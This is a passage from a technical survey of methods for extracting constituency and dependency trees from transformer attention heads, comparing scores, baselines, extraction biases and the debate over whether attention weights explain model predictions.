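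Kim, Choi and colleagues applied the method to eight models and tested it on the Penn Treebank. They did not train anything, but they used the 1,700 annotated trees of the validation section to choose the best distance and the best head, or the best layer if averaging its heads worked better. XLNet-base, a 2019 model that learns to predict words in varying orders, scored highest, with an F1 of 40.1. GPT-2 medium scored 39.4 and BERT-base 32.4. Random trees scored 18.1 and an XLNet with random weights scored 20.1, so training on text roughly doubled XLNet's score. But right-branching trees also scored 39.4, so only XLNet-base beat them, by 0.7 points. Kim, Choi and colleagues raised its score to 48.3 by building a preference for right-branching trees into the distances, so how much the attention itself contributes needs a closer look.

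The choice of heads carried over to a second dataset. On MNLI, a collection of shorter sentences with trees produced by a parser, the XLNet-base configuration chosen on the Penn Treebank scored 39.2, close to the 39.3 of the best possible configuration for MNLI. However, the right-branching tree scored 51.9, more than any of the models without the built-in preference.

Kim, Choi and colleagues also estimated the score a better distance measure could reach. They trained a linear layer on the hidden states of XLNet-base, using the treebank's training trees, and it scored 65.1. The same layer on an XLNet with random weights scored 41.2, slightly more than the untrained method scored using the trained model's attention. So the trained XLNet contains far more information about phrases than simple distances between rows reveal, but supervision can also produce a score of around 40 with hardly any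 contribution from the model.

### Searching all the trees with a chart

Top-down splitting looks only at the two words on either side of a gap. If one of them has an unusual row, the whole tree can go wrong. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, instead gave every span a cost c(*i*, *j*), the average distance over all pairs of words in it, and searched for the tree with the lowest total:

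cost(*i*, *j*) = c(*i*, *j*) + minₖ [ cost(*i*, *k*) + cost(*k*+1, *j*) ]

For a single word, c is 0. In the example, the distances within {the old dog} are .10, .25 and .30, so c is .22. For {dog chased cats}, which is not a phrase, c is .47. The tree with the lowest total is again ((the old) dog)(chased cats), whose three inner constituents add up to .22 + .10 + .30 = .62. The right-branching tree's total is 1.30. A variant that compares each word's row with the span's average row performs about equally well.

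Kim, Li and Lee also combined heads. They ranked all heads by their F1 on annotated validation trees and kept the best *K*, usually 20. Each head produces its own tree for a new sentence. To average the trees, the method turns each one into a list of distances, one for every gap between neighbouring words. The distance at a gap is the score of the span that the tree splits there. The method then averages the lists and splits the sentence top-down at the largest values.

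The best F1 among the models trained on English was 46.4, with XLNet. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports average scores for different versions of the method on the same eight models: 36.3 for top-down splitting, 39.0 for the chart search with a single head or layer, and 43.3 for the chart search with the best heads combined. Combining heads therefore helped more than switching to the exact chart search, as it had with dependencies.

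### Attention between and inside spans

The distance-based methods never use the fact that "chased" attends to "cats", only that their rows are similar. Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, worked with the weights between words directly. To decide where to cut a span, they average all the weights that run between the left part *L* and the right part *R*, in both directions:

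out(*L*, *R*) = Σ (Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼᵢ) / (2 |*L*| |*R*|), over all *i* in *L* and *j* in *R*

The method cuts where this out-association between the two parts is lowest. In the example, the four possible cuts have values of .14, .15, .07 and .15, so the first cut again comes after "dog". Inside {the old dog}, the value is .26 for a cut after "the" and .40 after "old". The method therefore returns (the (old dog))(chased cats), the tree that most linguists would prefer, although its F1 is also .80.

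A second version scores how well a span holds together as the average weight inside the span minus the average weight between the span and the rest of the sentence. For {the old dog}, this is .28 − .07 = .21. It then uses a chart search to find the tree whose spans have the highest scores.

Zeng and Xiong tested both versions on BERT-base. Using annotated validation trees, they found that three heads, in layers 4, 7 and 9, clearly outperformed the others. Averaging those heads' tables gave an F1 of 50.9 for out-association and 50.4 for the second version. The second version was slightly better on sentences of up to ten words (74.5 against 72.9), and Zeng and Xiong suspect that its estimates of attention inside a span become noisy in long sentences. Without annotated trees, they averaged all 144 heads, and F1 fell to 39.6 and 39.2, about the same as the right-branching tree.

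The score of 50.9 is much higher than the 42.7 that BERT-base reaches with the chart method and its best heads. This suggests that, in BERT, attention between words is better evidence of a phrase than similar attention rows are. But the gap may also come from how the results are averaged, since Zeng and Xiong average tables while Kim, Li and Lee average trees.

### Choosing heads with and without annotated trees

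The methods with the highest scores so far all needed annotated trees to find the right heads. Li and colleagues wanted to parse languages that have no treebank, so they looked for a way to rank heads using only raw sentences.

An obvious idea is to run the chart search on every head and prefer those whose best tree is cheapest. This fails because of heads in which every word attends to the same token. All the rows are then identical, all the distances are zero, and any tree costs nothing, so the heads with the least information about phrases rank highest. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a term x(*i*, *k*, *j*), the distance between the words of the left part and those of the right part. A head now does well if rows are similar within a phrase and different across its boundary. On its own, this term favours the opposite kind of useless head, one where every word attends to itself or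 to its neighbour, so that all rows differ. To balance the two, they give long spans more influence:

cost(*i*, *j*) = (*j* − *i* + 1)/*n* · ( c(*i*, *j*) + minₖ [ cost(*i*, *k*) + cost(*k*+1, *j*) − x(*i*, *k*, *j*) ] )

where *n* is the number of words in the sentence. They sort the heads by cost, keep those before the steepest rise in the curve, and combine their trees. The search for the steepest rise starts at the 30th head, because some noisy heads still rank near the top.

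The table below gives average F1 scores for the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models, each in two sizes.

| Heads used | Annotated trees needed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 heads with the cheapest trees | no | 31.6 |
| All heads | no | 38.0 |
| Heads ranked by Li and colleagues' formula | no | 39.8 |
| Best heads on validation trees | yes | 44.7 |

The ranking clearly improves on picking the lowest-cost trees, but it beats using all heads by less than two points, and its average is barely above the right-branching tree's 39.4. Three of the six models beat that baseline: XLNet-base (42.7), RoBERTa-base (42.1) and XLNet-large (41.1). Zeng and Xiong's method scores 39.6 on BERT-base, for which Li and colleagues report 37.1. Zeng and Xiong conclude that their method is worse when neither method uses annotated trees, but they compare their score with the 42.7 from XLNet-base.

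*Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, 2022) made fuller use of the annotated trees. Its greedy method ranks all heads by their F1 on the validation trees, then adds them to a set one at a time, keeping each head only if the combined trees improve. A second method, beam search, tracks several sets of heads instead of one. Kim also let a set include heads from different models. With 12 English and 4 multilingual models, greedy selection reached 55.3 and beam search 55.7. The best single model, the multilingual XLM-R, reached 48.5.

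Comparing the methods on BERT-base shows how much depends on the choice of heads.

| Method | Annotated trees used for | F1, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Split at the largest distance between neighbours | choosing a head or layer | 32.4 |
| Chart, best heads combined | choosing heads | 42.7 |
| Chart, greedy selection | choosing heads | 43.0 |
| Out-association, three heads | choosing heads | 50.9 |
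| Chart, heads ranked on raw text | nothing | 37.1 |
| Out-association, all heads | nothing | 39.6 |

Attention in BERT-base yields clearly better trees than the right-branching rule when annotated trees guide the choice of heads, but at best matches the rule without them. Zeng and Xiong found that one annotated sentence was enough to choose heads well for their method, and Kim's greedy selection over all 16 models scored 46.2 with one tree and 49.4 with 17. Researchers disagree about whether a method tuned on even a few trees can be called unsupervised.

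### Phrases that attention finds and misses

Researchers also compare methods by their recall for each phrase type, such as the percentage of gold noun phrases that appear in the extracted trees. A subordinate clause here is one introduced by a word such as "that" or "because". The last row is for an unsupervised parser that does not use attention weights.

| Method | Noun | Verb | Prepositional | Subordinate clause | Adjective | Adverb |
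|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 24 | 71 | 42 | 68 | 27 | 38 |
| Largest distance, XLNet-base | 56 | 26 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 68 |
| Ranked heads, XLNet-base | 58 | 31 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 72 |
| Out-association, BERT-base, three heads | 66 | 33 | 79 | 60 | 44 | – |
| Beam search over 16 models | 74 | 42 | 75 | 53 | 46 | 72 |
| Compound PCFG | 74 | 41 | 68 | 56 | 40 | 52 |

Trees built from attention recover noun phrases and adverb phrases well, and these tend to be short. Kim, Choi and colleagues noticed that certain words in adverb phrases, such as "ago", "too" and "far", have rows in the attention tables that differ sharply from their neighbours' rows, which makes the phrase easy to separate from the rest of the sentence. Results for prepositional phrases depend more on the method and the model. The simple splitting method recovered 67% of them from GPT-2 medium and 38% from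 XLNet-base.

None of the attention methods in the table finds even half of the verb phrases. The right-branching tree finds 71% of them with no information about the sentence, because an English verb phrase usually starts at the verb and runs to the end of the clause. An extracted tree can therefore have nearly the same F1 as a right-branching tree but recover different phrases. XLNet-base and the right-branching rule are less than a point apart overall, but the attention trees contain more than twice as many of the noun phrases and far fewer of the verb phrases. The dependency trees from the best translation heads were closer to a simple baseline, since they consisted mostly of links to the next word.

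To find out what the extracted trees contain, Li and colleagues trained a neural grammar on them and checked how many of its rules for combining phrases matched the Penn Treebank's. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of the rules matched, compared with 46% for a grammar trained on the gold trees. The two kinds of grammar did about equally well on the categories of single words, such as noun or verb, with 62% to 68% for the extracted trees and 66% for the gold trees. The extracted trees mainly lack information about how small phrases combine into larger ones.

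### Other languages

Because right-branching trees suit English so well, other languages are a useful test. Kim, Li and Lee applied their chart method to nine languages using XLM-R, a model trained on text in about a hundred languages. They chose the heads once with annotated trees from the language itself and once with English trees only. The last column of the table gives the better result from two unsupervised neural grammars that other researchers trained separately for each language and tuned on English trees.

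| Language | Heads chosen on its own trees | Heads chosen on English trees | Unsupervised grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.0 | – | 55.7 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 48.9 | 27.7 |
| French | 45.5 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Hebrew | 45.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Basque | 45.1 | 43.7 | 30.2 |
| Polish | 44.6 | 44.8 | 32.4 |
| Hungarian | 43.4 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| German | 41.6 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Swedish | 41.5 | 41.4 | 23.7 |

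Heads chosen on English work almost as well in other languages as heads chosen on those languages, except in Korean. Many of the same heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, are among the best 20 for several languages, and a few are for all nine. These heads capture something that is not specific to English word order. The method also beats trivial rules by a wider margin in other languages than in English. The right-branching tree scores 26.4 in French, 14.7 in German and 19.2 in Korean. In Korean, a random tree scores slightly higher, at 22.2. As in English, noun phrases are easier to find than verb phrases, and the method found more than half of the noun phrases in every language that Kim, Li and Lee could check.

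The exact scores are less certain than the overall pattern. For multilingual BERT with its best heads, Kim, Li and Lee report about 45 in French, while Li and colleagues report 35.9 for the same method. Their right-branching baselines for French differ even more, at 26.4 and 1.3 respectively. Punctuation is a likely cause. If the final full stop stays in the sentence, every constituent of a right-branching tree ends with it, but hardly any gold phrase does, so the baseline drops to nearly zero. Kim, Li and Lee state that they removed punctuation. Li and colleagues' baselines of 0.0 for Hebrew and Hungarian are consistent with leaving it in. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, and a large lead over a baseline of 1.3 is weak evidence of syntactic structure in attention.

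### Decoders

Results for decoders vary widely with the method. With simple splitting, GPT-2 medium scored 39.4 and BERT-base 32.4. With Li and colleagues' ranking, GPT-2 medium scored 29.1 and BERT-base 37.1.

Li and colleagues blame the mask, which stops each word from attending to later ones. A word can give weight to itself, but its left neighbour cannot give weight to it, so half the summed absolute difference between their rows is at least the later word's weight on itself, whether or not the two belong to the same phrase. The first word's row is always 1, 0, 0 and so on, so the first distance depends only on how the second word divides its weight. Annotated trees can help identify heads that are less affected, but a ranking based on the distances themselves cannot correct for this effect.

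Kim obtained 40.8 from GPT-2 medium with beam search and 45.8 from CTRL, a larger decoder from 2019, with greedy selection. These appear to be the most recent constituent scores from a decoder's attention. The work on Llama 3 and Qwen3 described earlier deals with dependencies, so it is an open question how well phrase trees can be recovered from the attention of current decoders. The out-association score would be a natural method to try, since it averages weights in both directions and the causal mask removes only one of them.

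### Comparison with purpose-built parsers

The compound PCFG in the table of phrase types is a grammar whose rules for building phrases each have a probability. A neural network learns it from raw sentences. It scores 55.2 on the Penn Treebank, almost the same as Kim's 55.7 from 16 models, and both used the validation trees for tuning. Researchers have continued to develop such grammars to learn syntax from unannotated text, for instance in *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025) and *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026).

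Supervised parsers score far higher than the methods in this section. Benepar, a neural parser from 2018, reaches an F1 of about 95 on the Penn Treebank, according to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026). Some supervised parsers can also leave a noun phrase flat, as the gold trees do, which the binary methods in this section cannot. *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing* (2026) is a recent paper on such parsers.

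Attention has the advantage only when annotated sentences are very scarce. Kim gave Benepar and his own method the same small samples of the validation trees.

| Annotated trees | Greedy selection, 16 models | Benepar |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 49.4 | 17.0 |
| 34 | 49.9 | 31.1 |
| 85 | 52.7 | 50.2 |
| 170 | 54.3 | 71.4 |
| 1,700 | 55.3 | 92.2 |

Extra trees help the attention method only a little, because they can improve the choice of heads but not the weights. Kim improved the results somewhat by using the extracted trees as training data. Benepar, trained on trees from the beam search instead of gold trees, scored 59.3, compared with 55.7 for the trees it was trained on. It also parsed the test set in 32 seconds, while the 16 models took 27 minutes. But the same parser scores higher than 59.3 when trained on 170 sentences annotated by hand.

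## Checking an extracted tree against trivial rules and chance

Many of the scores so far are within a few points of those from a rule that ignores the words. To show that attention does better than such a rule, a study needs a baseline that suits its data. It also needs evidence that the score doesn't come from the extraction method, from luck in choosing heads, or from word order and word association, which overlap with grammar.

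### Trivial rules in English and other languages

The right-branching tree's F1 of about 39 is specific to one English test set and one way of averaging. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling* (2020) gives 39.8 for the full Penn Treebank test set but 56.6 for sentences of up to ten words, which have far fewer possible trees. The 39.4 in the previous section averages the F1 scores of individual sentences, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, pooled the constituents of all sentences before computing F1 and got 35.8 for the right-branching tree.

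In other languages, a different trivial tree may be the strongest baseline. The table below shows some of the baselines that Li, Kim and colleagues computed. A left-branching tree always splits off the last word, and a balanced tree cuts each span in the middle.

| Language | Right-branching | Left-branching | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.4 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Basque | 22.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
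| Korean | 21.1 | 16.5 | 20.4 |
| German | 3.0 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Polish | 0.7 | 28.7 | 26.1 |

When they chose heads on raw English text and parsed Polish with multilingual BERT, F1 was 30.7, which is 30 points above the right-branching tree but only 2 above the left-branching one. The German right-branching score also varies between papers, as the French one did. It is 3.0 here, 8.0 in Li, Liu and colleagues' paper and 14.7 in Kim, Li and Lee's, so a baseline copied from another paper is of little use.

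The usual trivial rule for dependencies links each word to its neighbour. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) reports a UUAS of 49 for this rule on *Wall Street Journal* text. On a set of parallel treebanks, the rule scores 42 in English and German, 45 in French, 55 in Turkish and 58 in Korean. An extracted tree with a UUAS of 50 would therefore clearly improve on the rule in German but score below it in Korean.

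### Bias in the extraction method

Some methods favour right-branching trees by design. The preference that Kim, Choi and colleagues built into their distances, which raised XLNet-base from 40.1 to 48.3, is an extra term:

d̂ᵢ = dᵢ + λ · avg(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of gaps in the sentence, avg(d) is the average distance, and λ sets the strength of the bias. The bonus falls linearly from λ times the average distance at the first gap to zero at the last. Earlier gaps are therefore more likely to be cut first, and cutting them first produces a right-branching tree.

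The running example has four gaps with an average distance of .30, so the bonuses are .30λ, .20λ, .10λ and 0.

| Gap | No bias | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the / old | .10 | .25 | .55 | 1.00 |
| old / dog | .30 | .40 | .60 | .90 |
| dog / chased | .50 | .55 | .65 | .80 |
| chased / cats | .30 | .30 | .30 | .30 |

The tree is still ((the old) dog)(chased cats) at λ = 0.5 and at λ = 1.5, the value Kim, Choi and colleagues used. At λ = 2, the distances at the first three gaps are all .70. Above λ = 2, the distances fall from left to right, so the tree becomes purely right-branching and its F1 drops from .80 to .40.

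The bias overrides weak evidence much sooner. Suppose the distances were .28, .30, .32 and .30. Without the bias term, they give the same tree as before, but at λ = 0.5 they become .43, .40, .37 and .30, which give a right-branching tree. A head whose rows differ by nearly the same amount everywhere will therefore score about 39 in English, even if it has no information about phrases.

XLNet's 48.3 is well above what either the attention trees or the right-branching tree scores alone, so the term does not explain all of it. But the improvement is in the phrases that the right-branching rule already finds. Recall rose from 26% to 50% for verb phrases and from 35% to 62% for subordinate clauses, while recall for noun phrases fell from 56% to 53%. Kim, Choi and colleagues reported scores with and without the term, but they gave the untrained XLNet's score only without it.

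A parsing algorithm can also have an unintended bias. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examines a popular top-down parser that scores words instead of the gaps between them. The parser cuts the sentence just before the highest-scoring word. That word then has the highest score in the right-hand part, so the next cut there separates it from everything that follows. The parser can never produce ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)), because that tree groups "grow" with "branches". It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees over five words, but the share of trees it can produce falls towards zero as sentences get longer.

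With random scores, this parser is twice as likely to propose a phrase at the end of a sentence as one of the same length at the start. On the Penn Treebank test set, this bias raises F1 by only 1.6 points over choosing trees at random. The effect was much larger with scores from a trained LSTM, a recurrent network. The parser's trees reached 47.0 F1, while a mirror-image version, which puts the highest-scoring word in the left-hand part, reached 33.8 with the same scores. Some of that difference may reflect syntax rather than the parser's bias, if a high score marks the start of a phrase. Kim, Choi and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the gaps between words, which makes every binary tree reachable.

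Li, Liu and colleagues devised a test that works for any method. They trained one set of models on English and another on the same text with the words in reverse order, which turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one. An unbiased method should do equally well on both. Top-down splitting with BERT passed, scoring 24.9 and 25.2. A method that Wu and colleagues published in 2020, also used with BERT, scored 35.8 on normal English and 19.5 on reversed English. Its score on normal English matches the right-branching tree's to two decimal places.

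They also found that the mask in decoders creates a bias. With random attention and an unbiased parser, encoder-style attention scored about 18 on both normal and reversed English, but decoder-style attention scored 20.4 on normal English and 13.2 on reversed English. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all the words it can access shows why. The first word's row is 1, the second's is ½, ½, the third's is ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, and so on. The distance between neighbouring rows, measured as half the summed absolute difference, is then ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on. Repeatedly splitting the sentence at the largest distance therefore gives the right-branching tree.

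This could mean that GPT-2 medium's F1 of 39.4, the same as the right-branching tree's, comes from the mask. Its recall by phrase type suggests otherwise, since it found only 21% of verb phrases, while the right-branching tree found 71%. A bias in random attention also need not survive training, since Li, Liu and colleagues' trained GPT-2 scored 5 points higher on reversed English.

### Picking the best of hundreds of heads

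Suppose each of BERT-large's 384 heads has a true accuracy of 20% on some relation, and their errors are independent. With 27 test examples, a typical head gets five right, but the best of the 384 will probably get about 12, or 44%. With 2,700 examples, the best would score only about 22%. On clauses that serve as subjects, Htut and colleagues' best BERT-large head apparently got 13 of 27 right, so luck could account for most of that score.

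Choosing the head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another, as Kim, Choi and colleagues did, makes the reported score fair, but a small selection set can still lead to a poor choice. Kim, Li and Lee suggest this is one reason heads chosen on English did slightly better in Hebrew than heads chosen on Hebrew, for which they had only 500 validation sentences.

A head can score well for a reason unrelated to training, and held-out data does not rule this out. The control for this is to run the same search, including its bias term and any layers it trains, on an untrained copy of the model. Htut and colleagues' BERT-large with random weights, described earlier, was such a control for single dependencies.

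These problems can occur together, as in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021). Luo extracted a tree from each of the 144 heads in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, using top-down splitting and the right-branching term at λ = 1.5, and reported the highest scores on the test set.

| | F1 | Noun | Verb | Prepositional | Adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 39.46 | 25% | 72% | 42% | 38% |
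| Best BERT head | 39.47 | 46% | 69% | 57% | 65% |
| Best RoBERTa head | 39.60 | 48% | 69% | 57% | 66% |

Each column reports the best head for that column, so the scores in a row may come from different heads. Luo concludes that heads have learned part of constituency grammar but not all of it. The recall figures for noun and adverb phrases support the claim that heads have learned part of it. The F1 scores provide very little evidence, because a head with nearly equal distances would reach 39.46 from the bias term alone.

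Luo then fine-tuned both models on four tasks. Training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a sentence answers a question, raised the average F1 of heads in the upper layers, while training them to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing lowered it. The best head's F1 barely changed in most cases, but in RoBERTa it rose from 39.60 to 43.95 after training on question answering. The test set has 2,416 sentences, so a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

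Luo also disabled heads to test whether those with better trees mattered more. In recognizing duplicate questions, disabling the seven best heads in every layer of BERT lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than disabling the seven worst. In RoBERTa, disabling up to six of the worst heads per layer hurt performance on the same task more than disabling as many of the best. Since the ranking includes the right-branching term, a head may rank high partly because its distances are even.

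### Heads that only follow position

A decoder head that always attends to the previous word will find every dependency between neighbours. Sashida and colleagues checked for this by rescoring their heads without adjacent pairs, which lowered the *obl+case* score of Llama 3 8B from .695 to .488. We can also use their counts before and after to work out how many pairs were adjacent, and therefore what a previous-word head would score. The other columns show the range over GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

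| Path | Previous-word rule | Best head, all pairs | Best head, without adjacent pairs | Single dependency, without adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obl+case | .48 | .63–.71 | .49–.57 | .26–.41 |
| conj+cc | .42 | .46–.52 | .32–.37 | .39–.48 |
| nmod+case | .85 | .76–.83 | .37–.44 | .32–.45 |

For *nmod+case*, such as the path from "head" to "of" in "the head of a firm", the rule beats the best head in all three models. Llama 3 8B's score of .829 is therefore not evidence of syntax, even though it was the highest decoder score in the earlier table. The result for *obl+case* is much stronger evidence.

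Sashida and colleagues write that the main patterns persist without adjacent word pairs, but their claim that paths score higher than single dependencies holds only partly. Without those pairs, the path scores higher in four of the nine combinations of path and model: *obl+case* in all three models and *nmod+case* in Qwen3-8B. Removing adjacent pairs also doesn't rule out other positional rules, such as "two words back", so the remaining pairs need their own fixed-distance baseline.

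Positional heads can still be relevant to structure. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of random tokens with a hidden hierarchy. They arranged a few tokens into chunks such as *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, repeated the chunks in shuffled order, and in the harder version grouped them into larger chunks. To predict what follows *c*, a model has to track which chunk it is in, because *c* comes before *a* in *bca* and before *b* in *cba*.

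They then trained a probe on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe was over 90% accurate for a layer-13 head that simply attends to the previous token and for a layer-14 head that attends to several preceding tokens. When they disabled the layer-13 head, a head in the next layer could still find what had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it could almost never pick the copy from the right chunk.

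A tree extracted from the attention weights of the layer-13 head would be a plain chain of neighbours. The information about chunks is in the vectors that the head moves, which already contain context from earlier layers. So a positional pattern is a reason to reject the claim that the *weights* show hierarchy, but it doesn't show that the head plays no part in processing hierarchy. The finding comes from repeating patterns of random tokens, and it is unclear how far it extends to grammar.

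### Word association in place of grammar

"Dog" and "chased" often occur together, and one is also the subject of the other. A head might link them for either reason. Hoover and colleagues measured how well association alone recovers dependencies. For two words in a sentence, they asked a model how much more probable one becomes when the other is visible:

association(wᵢ, wⱼ) = log [ p(wᵢ | all other words) / p(wᵢ | all other words except wⱼ) ]

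If seeing "dog" makes "chased" four times as probable, the association is log 4. They computed this in both directions for every pair of words, added the two values, and found the tree with the largest total among those whose links do not cross.

On *Wall Street Journal* text, these trees had a UUAS of 46 for BERT-base, 47 for BERT-large and 45 for XLNet-base. Random trees scored 22, and trees that link each word to the next scored 49. BERT-large's trees contained 81% of the dependencies between neighbouring words but only 13% of the longer ones, hardly more than the 10% in random trees. XLNet-base's trees contained 25% of the longer ones. Replacing words with their parts of speech did not help, and neither did training a recurrent model to reconstruct syntax trees.

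Association and grammar therefore share about half their links, and many of the shared links join neighbouring words. An attention tree with a UUAS of 45 to 50, like those from the models Samuel and colleagues tested, could come from association, adjacency or syntax. The 52.0 UAS that Limisiewicz and colleagues got by combining BERT heads is harder to explain without syntax, since UAS also requires each link to have the right direction.

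Nonsense sentences test more directly whether an extraction method tracks grammar. "The old cloud married spoons" has the same tree as "the old dog chased cats", but its words have no reason to occur together. A method that tracks grammar should do about as well on both. In 2021, Rowan Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes of hidden states on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and the probes did considerably worse on them than on ordinary sentences.

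Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, cite that result but found evidence pointing the other way. They trained probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large and checked which dependencies the probes missed. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy. Distance mattered far more, and putting three words between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. They expect probes to be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deeply nested dependencies. The two findings may be compatible, because unexpected words in real sentences still appeared in the model's training data, unlike invented words. Both studies used hidden states, but the same sentences would work equally well for testing attention.

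### Disagreement with the annotation scheme

A low score can mislead too. Li, Kim and colleagues point out that a model may learn valid phrases that don't match the annotators' guidelines, and choosing attention heads with gold trees would then hide those phrases. The annotation scheme also changes the baseline. SUD, an alternative to Universal Dependencies, treats prepositions as the older Stanford scheme does. In the earlier example "slept in the garden", linking neighbours recovers one of the three dependencies in Universal Dependencies and two in SUD, so the same rule's UUAS on the same sentence rises from 33% to 67%.

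Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) in 13 languages by training probes on the hidden states of BERT and ELMo, an earlier recurrent model. UD fitted better overall, and by a wide margin in Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted better in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

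This preference correlated strongly with how much taller the SUD trees were, and they are much taller in languages with many function words, such as prepositions and articles. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes do worse on deeply nested dependencies, so a scheme with taller trees may score lower because it is harder for a probe to fit, rather than because it is a worse match for how the models represent grammar. Results from attention may also favour a different scheme than results from hidden states.

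### A checklist for extracted trees

1. Compute right-branching, left-branching, balanced and random trees on the same sentences, with the same punctuation and averaging, and compare with the best of them. For dependencies, use the best fixed distance.
2. Report recall by phrase type and by distance between words.
3. Run the parser on random scores, and report results with any bias term set to zero. If retraining is affordable, test on reversed text.
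4. Choose heads, layers and settings on separate sentences, and state how many heads were in the search and how many examples each score rests on.
5. Put an untrained copy of the model through the whole procedure, including the search.
6. Remove adjacent pairs, then compare the rest with the best remaining fixed distance.
7. Test on grammatical nonsense.
8. Score against a second annotation scheme, with new baselines for it.

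## What attention weights leave out

All the scores so far count a large attention weight as a strong link between two words. But the amount of information a head moves also depends on the vectors it multiplies by those weights, and much of a word's hidden state bypasses attention.

### From a weight to a change in the hidden state

Suppose that in some head "cats" gives .80 of its weight to BERT's separator and .20 to "chased". If the transformed vectors (the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix) have only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

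| Source | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | .80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| chased | .20 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 |

"Chased" has a quarter of the separator's weight but contributes five times as much.

The layer then adds the head's output, (0.08, 0.40), to the existing hidden state of "cats" through the residual connection. If the old hidden state was (3, 4), the new one is (3.08, 4.40), and nearly all of it bypassed attention. The table of weights doesn't show this, since even the weight that a word gives itself applies only to what the head adds from that word.

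In deeper layers, the word labels on an attention table become less reliable because each hidden state already contains information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated this mixture in BERT-base from gradients, which show how strongly a small change in an input token would affect a hidden state. A word's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of its hidden state after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. A trained linear map could still identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer hidden states. The label "dog" in layer 8 is therefore still correct, but another word may attend to "dog" for information that came from the words around it.

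Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move must still put its weight somewhere. Tokens that absorb this spare weight are called attention sinks. In decoders the sink is often the first token, and in BERT it is often the separator. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the vertical stripes that appear in BERT's attention tables when many words attend to the same token. They had expected the stripes to mark linguistic features such as nouns or subjects, but found that they came almost entirely from the separator and the special token at the start.

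Clark and colleagues had suspected that attention to the separator token does nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how this works. For the separator, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −.69, so short vectors tend to cancel out large weights. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −.06.

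### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about these problems in text classification. They disagreed, for example, about whether a large attention weight on "waste" in a film review shows that the model classified the review as negative because of that word.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights need not explain a model's prediction. They mainly studied a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer that averages the hidden states for the classifier. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing those weights should change the prediction.

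Neither was generally true. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and gradient-based importance averaged .37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was around .1. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights at random, which often made little difference to the output. To find the alternative weights described earlier, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than .01. For one negative review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. In some cases, such as when the model recognized diabetes in a hospital discharge summary, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are decisive.

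Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed inputs by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1, then checked whether the classification changed. In their main model, which attends to the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. When they removed inputs one after another, removing them in order of gradient often changed the classification sooner than removing them in order of attention weight.

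Both studies found that the results depended on how much the network mixed the words before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about .65 on the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. Serrano and Smith found that, without an encoder, attention weights ranked inputs about as well as gradients did, or better.

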